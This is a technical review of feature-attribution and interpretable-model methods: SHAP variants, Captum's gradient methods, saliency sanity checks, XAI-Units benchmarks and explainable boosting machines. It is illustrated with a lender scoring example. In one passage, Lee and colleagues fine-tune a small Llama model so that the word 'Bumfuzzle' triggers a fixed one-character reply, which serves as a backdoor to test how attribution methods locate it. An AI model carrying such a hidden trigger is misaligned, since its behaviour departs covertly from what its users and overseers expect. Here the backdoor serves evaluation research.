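The critics don't blame Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep it and change v, the function that gives the value of each set of features:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit in an order only if the features before it don't guarantee the prediction and adding it does. In the two-feature model, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The next table shows the corrected scores for the lender's applicant at (1, 0.8, 1).

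| What must stay the same | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score, 1.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The score, to within 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| The approval | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

When computed exactly, these scores are zero for all irrelevant features and no others. They also work for models that output unordered categories, which can't be meaningfully averaged. Unlike SHAP, they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much, because they are never negative and always add up to 1.

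Exact scores that respect relevance are hard to compute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values* describes a family of logical circuits for which exact SHAP scores are quick to compute but deciding relevance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, any exact score that respects relevance would therefore be slow to compute on some of these circuits. In 2026 Létoffé and colleagues still described exact computation as an open research topic.

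Their program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random orders of the features. With the settings in their experiments, each estimate should be within 0.0015 of the true value with a probability of at least 98.5%. To check whether a set of features guarantees a complex model's prediction, nuSHAP looks for exceptions in a sample of inputs, which can be the training data, rather than among all possible inputs.

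This shortcut can bring back the problem the corrected scores were meant to solve. One example is the model f(x1, x2) = x1, from the debate over conditional Shapley values, with training data in which the two features are always equal. Every row with x2 = 1 has an output of 1, so x2 appears to guarantee the prediction. Both features then get a corrected score of 1/2, although the model ignores x2. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from a sample are accurate about the data but not necessarily about the model.

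Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two methods' feature rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the top three features. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is fair for MNIST, where the average agreement was 0.0, and for the insurance dataset coil2000, where it was below 0.1. It is too strong for the iris flower dataset, where agreement was 0.84, although some agreement is unavoidable with only four features to rank. Low agreement shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which is the better explanation.

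nuSHAP was faster on the larger problems, taking an average of 48.9 seconds per image on MNIST against 281.3 for SHAP. But it reused samples that SHAP had already drawn, so its times may leave out much of the cost of running the model.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot settle

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2024) reached a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, without using abductive explanations. They ask whether someone who sees only the attribution scores can work out how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

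The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues cover attribution methods that obey two of the Shapley axioms, linearity and efficiency (which they call completeness). SHAP obeys both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, in which models can behave the same near the input but differently far from it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition.

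Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule uses the scores to answer "raises" or "lowers", its lowest success rate among models for which "raises" is correct and its lowest success rate among models for which "lowers" is correct add up to at most 1. A coin toss that ignores the scores also reaches a total of 1.

A change to the lender's model shows why. The applicant is (1, 0.8, 0.8), and each feature's background values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Model A is the original, in which repayment history adds 0.5 · x3. In model B it adds 0.5 · h(x3), where h rises linearly from 0 to a peak of 1 at x3 = 0.75, then falls linearly to 0 at x3 = 1.

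| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the applicant | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| SHAP score of x1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SHAP score of x2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| SHAP score of x3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Score if x3 rises to 0.81 | 1.405 | 1.38 |
| Score if x3 rises to 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The SHAP scores are identical because both versions of the repayment term have the same value at 0.8 and the same average. Yet an applicant who improved to a perfect repayment history would keep the loan under model A and lose it under model B. Taking the positive score of 0.15 as encouragement to improve x3 would therefore be sound only under model A. The corrected SHAP scores for the approval don't distinguish the models either, since they are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 in both.

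The critics exploited this weakness with −59 and 21. Outputs far from the input change the average, which changes the scores. The example also shows that "the right thing" means little for a model that adds up separate terms. SHAP correctly reports how far the repayment term is above its average, but that doesn't show whether the term is rising or falling.

The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that SHAP is uninformative about every model in use. If someone knows that a model is linear, they can recover a feature's coefficient exactly by dividing its interventional SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average, provided that difference isn't zero. This calculation relies on knowing that the model is linear, which is information the scores don't contain.

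Bilodeau and colleagues extend their results to two common uses of attribution: finding features that a model should not rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They found that once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly in this way can outperform more complex attribution methods. In the lender's case, a single run with x3 set to 1 is enough to tell model A from model B.

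Direct queries also have limits. A run with x3 = 1 gives no information about x3 = 0.9, unless one assumes that the model's output changes smoothly or in only one direction. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 features would take 10²⁰ runs. Queries work best for a narrow question, such as what one applicant could change to get a loan.

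## Captum: gradient-based explanations of neural networks

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a model by running it on many altered inputs. Neural networks allow a faster method because they consist of simple operations whose slopes a program can calculate exactly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so deleting them one at a time takes 150,528 runs of the network, while the same two passes give the slopes for all of them.

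Captum is Meta's library for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning package. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a common interface for gradient methods, such as integrated gradients, and methods that alter the input, such as feature ablation. Many of the methods can also explain the output in terms of an inner layer, or a single neuron in terms of the input. Using eight graphics processors instead of one cut the time to explain a photograph from 42 to 15 seconds with integrated gradients and from 140 to 22 seconds with ablation.

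Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, and the network's output must change gradually with its input. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### From slopes to contributions

Three of Captum's methods use the gradient in increasingly elaborate ways:

saliency: ∂f/∂xi

input times gradient: xi · ∂f/∂xi

integrated gradients: (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

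In the last formula, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line from the reference to the input. For each feature, the method averages the slope along this line and multiplies it by the change in the feature's value from the reference to the input.

For the lender's applicant at (1, 0.8, 1), with zeros as the reference, all three methods give 1, 0 and 0.5. The slopes are the same at every point on the line from the reference to the applicant, and the two features with non-zero slopes both have the value 1, so multiplying the slopes by the feature values doesn't change them.

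The methods disagree when the slope at the input differs from the slope along the rest of the path. Suppose the lender counts repayment history in full up to a cap, replacing 0.5 · x3 with min(x3, 0.5). The applicant still scores 1.5. A slightly better or worse history would not change the score, so saliency and input times gradient both give x3 zero. As x3 rises from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives x3 the 0.5 that it contributed.

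Like Shapley values, the scores from integrated gradients are complete, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x′). Captum approximates the integral with a finite number of steps and can report the remaining gap, which it calls the convergence delta. In the worked example on Captum's project page, the gap is less than one millionth. A large gap means the calculation needs more steps, but a small one shows only that the total is right, not that the method has divided it correctly.

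### Why the second income record gets nothing

The Shapley values for the same applicant are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. They also add up to 1.5, but they give x2 a share that integrated gradients does not.

Both methods add up changes in the score on the way from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.8, 1), but they take different routes. Integrated gradients raises all features together, so the first income record is α and the second is 0.8α at every point on its line. The first is always larger, so the second never affects the score. The Shapley value raises one feature at a time. In half of the possible orders, the second record rises before the first and adds 0.8 to the score, so its average contribution is 0.4. Any continuous route between the same two points produces the same total, so completeness can't be used to choose between the methods.

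According to Captum's project page, a zero score means "no contribution from that particular feature". For x2, this is right if someone wants to know what happens when the lender deletes that record alone, but misleading if they want to know whether the record matters as a backup.

The straight route also makes the attributions change abruptly when the two records are nearly equal. For an applicant at (0.81, 0.8, 1), the first record gets an attribution of 0.81 and the second gets 0. For an applicant at (0.79, 0.8, 1), the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.8. The Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.41 and 0.40 to 0.395 and 0.405.

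Changing the reference changes the path. If the lender compares the original applicant with someone who has 0.5 on the second record and zeros elsewhere, the second record is larger for the first 71% of the path. Integrated gradients then gives the second record 0.21 and the first 0.29. If the reference has 0.9 on every feature, the scores are 0.1, 0 and 0.05, which equal the Shapley values for that reference.

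For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention black, white and the average of the two as common references. With a black reference, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because its value doesn't change between the reference and the input, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Captum uses a reference of zeros by default.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces the many steps of integrated gradients with one comparison. It runs the network on the input and on the reference, then passes credit backwards from the output. At each non-linear operation it uses

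multiplier = (output − reference output) / (input − reference input)

where the ordinary gradient would use the slope. For the capped repayment history the multiplier is (0.5 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.5, so x3 again gets 0.5. On the small network in Captum's worked example, the two methods give the same scores to four decimal places. Captum's *DeepLift* page recommends DeepLIFT for large datasets because it is much faster. Captum implements only this "Rescale" rule and not RevealCancel, the method's other rule.

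DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a programmer wrote the model. Captum's source code, as posted on its website in June 2026, has a rule for PyTorch's "maximum" function, which compares two separate values. The rule averages over the two orders of adding them. If the lender's program uses this function, DeepLIFT gives the Shapley values, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. If the program instead puts the two records in one list and picks the largest entry, another rule gives that entry all the credit, and the scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The two programs return the same score for every applicant, and integrated gradients explains them identically because it depends only on the function the program computes and the route.

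Some implementations have no special rule for certain operations and fall back on the ordinary gradient. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from a library for models of biological sequences, explains that the software usually keeps a list of operations to override and that most implementations hide this from the user. The convergence delta can help detect a missing rule, which often keeps the attributions from summing to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

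### The randomisation test

Researchers often judged gradient methods by looking at the pictures they produce, called saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is unreliable. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed replacing a network's trained parameters with random numbers and explaining the same image again. The explanation should change, because the network has lost everything it learned. The paper randomised each network in stages, from the output layer down until the whole network was random, and compared the explanations at each stage. It tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks on images of digits and clothing.

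The plain gradient changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change no matter how much of the network was random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM cannot help with tasks such as finding errors in a model.

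With integrated gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the bird's shape remains even when the gradients are noise.

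A companion test trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which is listed on Captum's project page, supports part of this result. The methods that left the backward pass unmodified all responded to randomisation, as did DeepLIFT. But other researchers questioned whether failing the test proves that a method ignores the model.

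The result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained different networks to recognise different objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to recognise, and the maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test.

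Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test rewards a method when its two maps are dissimilar. Two unrelated patterns of noise are very dissimilar, so a method that returned random numbers would score extremely well. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good scores.

The other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, random or not. A faithful explanation must therefore give the grass zero both times, and the test penalises it for the similarity. In ResNet-34, whose connections can skip layers, the outputs for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer. They also found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed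 integrated gradients and the plain gradient in a test that blurred parts of the image. Blurring has the usual problems of replacing features, but the result shows that the two kinds of evidence can lead to opposite conclusions.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This made gradient-based methods look worse, and the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps and calculates

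( ξ(random) − ξ(original) ) / ξ(original)

where ξ is the entropy, or disorder, of the scores in an explanation. The entropy should rise when the whole network becomes random. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best.

Passing any version of the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose someone reverses every sign in the gradient, so that the lender's applicant gets −1, 0 and −0.5. The reversed scores change as much under randomisation as the correct ones do and have the same entropy, so they would get the same test results. A test can catch this error only by comparing the scores with ones known to be correct.

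### Networks with known answers

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide such a test in *XAI-Units*. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, and specified the correct attributions. They then applied Captum's implementations of several methods to 1,000 inputs per network and repeated everything five times. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks.

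The simplest network returns a weighted sum of ten features. In the "conflicting" network, each feature is paired with a second feature that can cancel its effect. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature reading usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the "interacting" network, the second feature instead determines which of two weights the first receives, as when salary matters more for some age groups than for others.

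The table shows the mean squared difference from the specified answers, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting | Conflicting, trained network | Interacting | Interacting, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
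| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME, plain regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| LIME, Lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

All the methods did well on the weighted sum. In the handcrafted conflicting network, a cancelled feature and its companion both have a gradient of zero, so the gradient methods assign zero importance to both. These methods had smaller errors on the trained networks, perhaps because those networks spread the cancellation over many neurons.

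Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to fitting a linear surrogate to a non-linear model. This can't fully explain KernelSHAP's errors, because KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling. The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 must therefore come mostly from how accurately the two programs estimated those values. It shows the risk of running KernelSHAP with too few samples on 20 features, but it is no reason to prefer one definition over the other.

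Some of the other tests are harder to interpret. In one, the network responds to features that are zero, as a heart-risk model should respond to a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues think a good method should give such a feature a non-zero score. But their formula for the correct answer replaces features with zero, so a feature that is already zero gets a score of zero.

Lee and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on the shape in images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, the gradient methods put about 95% of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. The transformer may really have used the background. Nobody knows the correct attribution, because these networks were trained and their weights were not set by hand.

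### Who decides what is correct

The specified answers come from ablation, and for conflicts and interactions they depend on which feature is ablated first. Suppose a network gives income a weight of 1 if the lender has verified it and 0.2 otherwise. For an applicant with a verified income of 1, the network returns 1.

| | Income | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Remove income first, then verification | 1.0 | 0 |
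| Remove verification first, then income | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the interaction test, Lee and colleagues remove the income-like feature first. Their reference answer for this applicant would be 1 and 0, which matches what the gradient methods return in their handcrafted networks. If the features were removed in the opposite order, the gradient methods would have a squared error of 0.64 on each feature. The Shapley values lie halfway between the reference answers for the two orders, so their squared error is 0.16 on each feature either way and they can never get a perfect score.

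In the conflict test, Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first. If that feature reduces a contribution of 1 to 0, the correct answer is +1 for the contribution and −1 for the cancellation. The gradient methods give 0 and 0, so they fail. But a conflict is an interaction in which one of the two weights is zero, so 0 and 0 would have been correct under the rule from the interaction test.

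The order in the conflict test is defensible, since a doctor would want to know that the drug had masked the meaning of the temperature. But it is a judgement about what an explanation should convey, and both the low error of Shapley sampling on conflicts and the zero error of integrated gradients on interactions depend on that judgement.

These answers don't automatically favour ordinary ablation, which removes one feature at a time and then puts it back. Ablation is half right in both examples, giving 0 and −1 in the conflict example and 1 and 0.8 in the interaction example. Lee and colleagues did not include feature ablation in these tests.

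### A misplaced step in DeepLIFT

One of the handcrafted networks revealed a fault in Captum. The network calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Some features add the same amount to every logit, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while every other method in the comparison had an error of 0.000.

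DeepLIFT's inventors recommended explaining the logits and then normalising by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. Captum instead normalised when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits. When Lee and colleagues added the normalisation to the logit explanations, the error fell from 0.991 to zero.

Captum has since removed the misplaced normalisation at the softmax, but the source code on its website in June 2026 doesn't include the recommended step for logits. Users who want the correct result still have to select the logits and do the normalisation themselves.

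A two-class example shows why this matters. Let the logits be s + c and c, where s and c are features that both equal 1 and the reference is zero. The probability of the first class rises from 0.50 to 0.73, entirely because of s. For a network that ends in PyTorch's standard softmax layer, the current formula gives s and c about 0.12 each, because it uses only the first logit, which c also raises. Explaining the logits and subtracting the averages gives 0.5 for s and 0 for c. The convergence delta would not reveal the problem, since the two attributions from the current formula add up to the correct total.

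### Language models and the trigger word

Captum also has wrappers that apply its methods to language models. They treat pieces of the prompt as the features and the model's probability for a given response as the output. Lee and colleagues used the wrappers with ablation, Shapley sampling, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. Users were reporting a bug in the gradient wrapper on Captum's *Issues* page by March 2024. In July 2026, Captum's project page still described the library as a beta version and did not mention language models.

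To test these explanations, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and both responded to the trigger every time. They trained the "deterministic" version more intensively, and it lost much of its general ability, solving only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with about 50% for the original model.

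The scores below are the share of positive attribution that fell on the trigger word, so a perfect score is 1. They are averages over 1,000 prompts, or 100 for Shapley sampling because it is slow.

| Method | Ordinary version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

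Here the test does favour ablation. Its correct answer is that only the trigger matters, and in the deterministic version removing a word changes the output only if that word is the trigger, which is exactly what ablation measures. The perfect score confirms that the training worked and that Captum's code runs correctly, but it is not independent evidence that ablation gives better explanations of other models.

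Ablation scored only 0.078 on the ordinary version, but the values it assigns to words are by definition the effects of replacing them. Replacing words other than the trigger must therefore have changed the probability of the response too, even though the model always gave that response when the trigger was present. In that case the assumed answer is wrong about the model, and a method that gave the trigger all the credit would be less faithful to those effects than ablation.

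Shapley sampling's score of 0.669 is harder to explain. If the output depended only on whether the trigger was present, the exact Shapley values would also assign all the attribution to the trigger. The shortfall must come from sampling error or from the model's behaviour when many words are missing at once, which never happens in ablation. Lee and colleagues again blame non-linearity for the low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP, but a model that reacted only to one word would be a linear function of whether that word was present.

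Integrated gradients has a separate problem with text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the straight line from the list for a blank space to the list for a word passes through lists that don't correspond to any word. The gradients at those points describe how the model responds to inputs that no text could produce.

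## InterpretML: models that can be read directly

Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME explain models that are already trained. Microsoft's InterpretML library includes LIME and SHAP, but its main contribution is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model whose own parts serve as the explanation. An EBM adds up one curve for each feature and a surface for some pairs of features. Anyone can plot these and read a prediction off them, so there is no separate explanation to check against the model. But an equally accurate model might use the features differently, and the curves may not show how the features affect real outcomes.

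### How the library builds an EBM

InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* gives the model's form as

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β0 is a constant, each fj is a curve for one feature, and each fjk is a surface for a pair of features. The link function g depends on the type of outcome. For a numerical output such as the lender's score, it usually changes nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, it converts the probability to log-odds, so the terms sum to the log-odds.

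Statisticians have used sums of curves, called generalized additive models, since the 1980s. InterpretML learns the curves by boosting, which adds many tiny decision trees, each correcting a little of the error that the previous ones left. Slides by Caruana (2020), one of the method's developers, and InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* describe the main steps and the default settings:

1. Divide each feature's range into at most 1,024 bins.
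2. Fit a tree with a single split to the current errors, using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of it to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling until the error on held-out data stops falling.
4. Freeze the curves, and rank the pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, using a quick test called FAST.
5. Boost a surface for each of the top pairs in the same way.
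6. Repeat the process on 14 different samples of the data and average the results.

The small steps and strict rotation are meant to stop the order of the features from mattering. However, the default settings no longer use strict rotation. Since February 2024 they have included "greedy" steps, which go to whichever feature would reduce the error most. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that this can change the learned curves.

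To make a prediction, the EBM looks up the applicant's value on every curve and surface, adds the results and applies the link function. The contributions in its explanation are the same numbers, so a user can check that they add up to the prediction.

### The lender's model in curves and surfaces

A sum of one-feature curves can't reproduce the lender's rule, max(x1, x2) + 0.5 · x3. In such a sum, raising the second income record, x2, from 0 to 0.8 must add the same amount for every applicant. Under the lender's rule, it adds 0.8 if the first income record, x1, is 0, but adds nothing if x1 is 1.

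Suppose an EBM learns the rule from applicants whose features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, independently of each other. The curves with the smallest average squared error are

f1 = x1²/2 − 1/6,  f2 = x2²/2 − 1/6,  f3 = x3/2 − 1/4

with a constant of 11/12. The remaining error depends only on the two income records, so one surface removes it:

f12 = max(x1, x2) − (x1² + x2²)/2 − 1/3

For the applicant at (1, 0.8, 1), the prediction is the total of one column:

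| Term | Curves only | Curves and one surface |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Curve for x1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Curve for x2 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Curve for x3 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Surface for x1 and x2 | – | −0.153 |
| Total | 1.653 | 1.500 |

The version without a surface would also make wrong decisions. It would approve an applicant at (0.8, 0.8, 0.7) with a score of 1.32, but the lender's rule gives 1.15, which is too low for approval. With the surface, the formula matches the rule exactly. A real EBM would only come close, because by default it stores surfaces as grids with at most 64 bins per feature.

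The curve and the surface have to be read together. If the second income record falls from 0.8 to 0, its curve falls by 0.32 but the surface rises by 0.32, so the score stays at 1.5. Someone who saw only the curve would wrongly conclude that the record affected this applicant's score. The EBM shows the interaction as a separate term, whereas SHAP divides the surface equally between the two records, giving them the same shares of 0.26 and 0.08 that it produced with background data of this kind.

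### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for models that can be read directly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a person refused bail or a loan can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

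Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. She argued that methods often differ little in accuracy on tables of meaningful features, and that a readable model helps people find mistakes in the data. When many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The first part of the argument is a valid objection to surrogates that stand in for a whole model. It doesn't show that every post hoc explanation is false, because an explanation can be incomplete and still true. For instance, deleting the applicant's repayment history does lower the score by 0.5, although the effect may differ for other applicants. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes the more modest argument that post hoc explanations may be unfaithful, so readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based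 on tables.

### The cost in accuracy

The results on accuracy are mixed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with XGBoost at its default settings on six tabular datasets, five of which appear below. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Measure | EBM, curves only | EBM with surfaces | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
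| Bicycle hire | Error (lower is better) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | Error (lower is better) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Income | AUC (higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | AUC (higher is better) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

Both versions of the EBM beat XGBoost on the sixth dataset, survival on the Titanic. The EBM with surfaces matched or beat XGBoost on four of the six datasets. Adding surfaces made little difference on the classification tasks but halved the error for bicycle hire, where the features interact strongly.

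EBMs do worse against carefully tuned competitors. In *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated comparison of methods on tabular data, a tuned EBM had a rating of 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, and 1,569 for the leader, a neural network. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that 1,000 is the rating of a random forest with default settings and that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM about 80% of the time. The differences in error were more modest. On average, the best method's error on a dataset was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

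Opaque models have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena results in which neural networks pre-trained for tabular data hold the top places. Kumo-Tabular leads with a rating of 1,957, while tuned LightGBM has 1,411. Ratings from the two dates aren't strictly comparable because the competitors changed, but LightGBM has gone from 37 points behind the leader to about 550. Choosing an EBM over the best available model now probably sacrifices more accuracy than it did in 2025. Rudin's claim may still hold for a particular dataset, and a lender can find out by training both kinds of model on its own records.

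### Images, text and too many terms

Images and text are difficult for additive models because a single feature means little on its own. A curve for one pixel would show how its brightness affects the prediction, but that pixel may show a bird in one photograph and sky in the next. Even a small colour photograph contains more than 11 billion pairs of values, and one pair reveals little about a shape. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but neural networks as generally the best where data is plentiful.

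Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. People can look at the examples, but a neural network still computes the similarity, and nobody can read that calculation directly.

Even on tabular data, an EBM can have too many terms to read. By default, InterpretML adds three surfaces per feature for classification and five for regression, so a regression model with 20 features has 20 curves and 100 surfaces. According to InterpretML, regression accuracy is best with roughly 25 to 50 surfaces per feature, but that many are unreadable in most cases. Users can also add terms for three or more features. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, such terms still allow exact explanations of single predictions, but not an exact picture of the whole model.

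Koike objects that the individual plots are often unreadable too. For the Titanic data, he cut the number of surfaces to half the number of features, but still found the plots too numerous and the curves for age and fare too irregular to show a trend. His alternative, BAM, allows only simple hills and valleys, each over a pair of features. With 15 of these shapes, its error for bicycle hire was 66.0, between the errors of the two EBM versions. For California house prices, its error was 0.589, worse than both.

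An EBM with 120 terms remains faithful because the terms are the model. Readers who look only at the largest terms are relying on a summary, which can mislead them as a post hoc explanation can. For the lender's applicant, a list without the surface would attribute 0.153 to the second income record, although the record had no effect.

### Several ways to divide the same model

An EBM's predictions don't uniquely determine its terms. Anything in a curve can move into a surface, and part of a surface can move into the curves. All three rows below come from formulas that give every applicant the same score as the lender's rule.

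| Division | Constant | x1 | x2 | Surface | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible in the curves | 0.917 | 0.333 | 0.153 | −0.153 | 0.25 |
| Income only in the surface | 0.917 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Surface corrects for double counting | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the identity max(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − min(x1, x2). All three rows are correct, but two readers who compared only the curves would disagree about whether the second income record matters.

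The usual way to settle the division between the curves and the surface is to move as much as possible into the curves, until the surface averages zero along every row and column. InterpretML has a utility for this, called purification. But the averages depend on the data, so the contributions can change even when the lender's rule does not. If the first income record ranged only from 0.5 to 1 in the lender's files, the same method would give this applicant 0.21 for the first record, 0.05 for the second and −0.05 for the surface.

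### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Correlated features are a harder problem because the data may not determine the model. Suppose the two income records agree for every past applicant. Then x1, x2 and their average all predict equally well. Strict rotation would split the credit about evenly, while greedy training could give nearly all of it to one record. The resulting models would give different results only for applicants whose two records differ. For someone at (1, 0.6, 1), a model that used only the first record would give 1.5 and approve the loan, and one that used only the second would give 1.1 and refuse it.

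Correlated features can also undermine a user's constraints on the model. For example, a lender might require that a better repayment history never lowers the score. InterpretML warns that if this rule is imposed during training, the model may compensate through a correlated feature, which hides the violation. It recommends adjusting the curve for repayment history after training instead.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found such differences in real data. They trained several kinds of additive model on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. An EBM trained in rotation and a purely greedy version had similar AUCs, 74.3% and 74.5%, but the first showed a clear effect of race and the second almost none.

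Both curves are faithful to their models. The flat one correctly shows that the greedy model makes almost no direct use of the race column. The model's predictions could still be racially biased, because correlated features can carry the same information. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone looking for bias use models that spread credit across many features. The greedy steps in InterpretML's current defaults could work against this, but the defaults mix them with rotation, and Chang and colleagues didn't test that mixture.

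The choice of model type can matter as much. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and selected the cases that all five classified the same way. In 35.4% of pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation of the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated high-risk, prior convictions had the largest share of the attribution in XGBoost, while age had the largest share in logistic regression.

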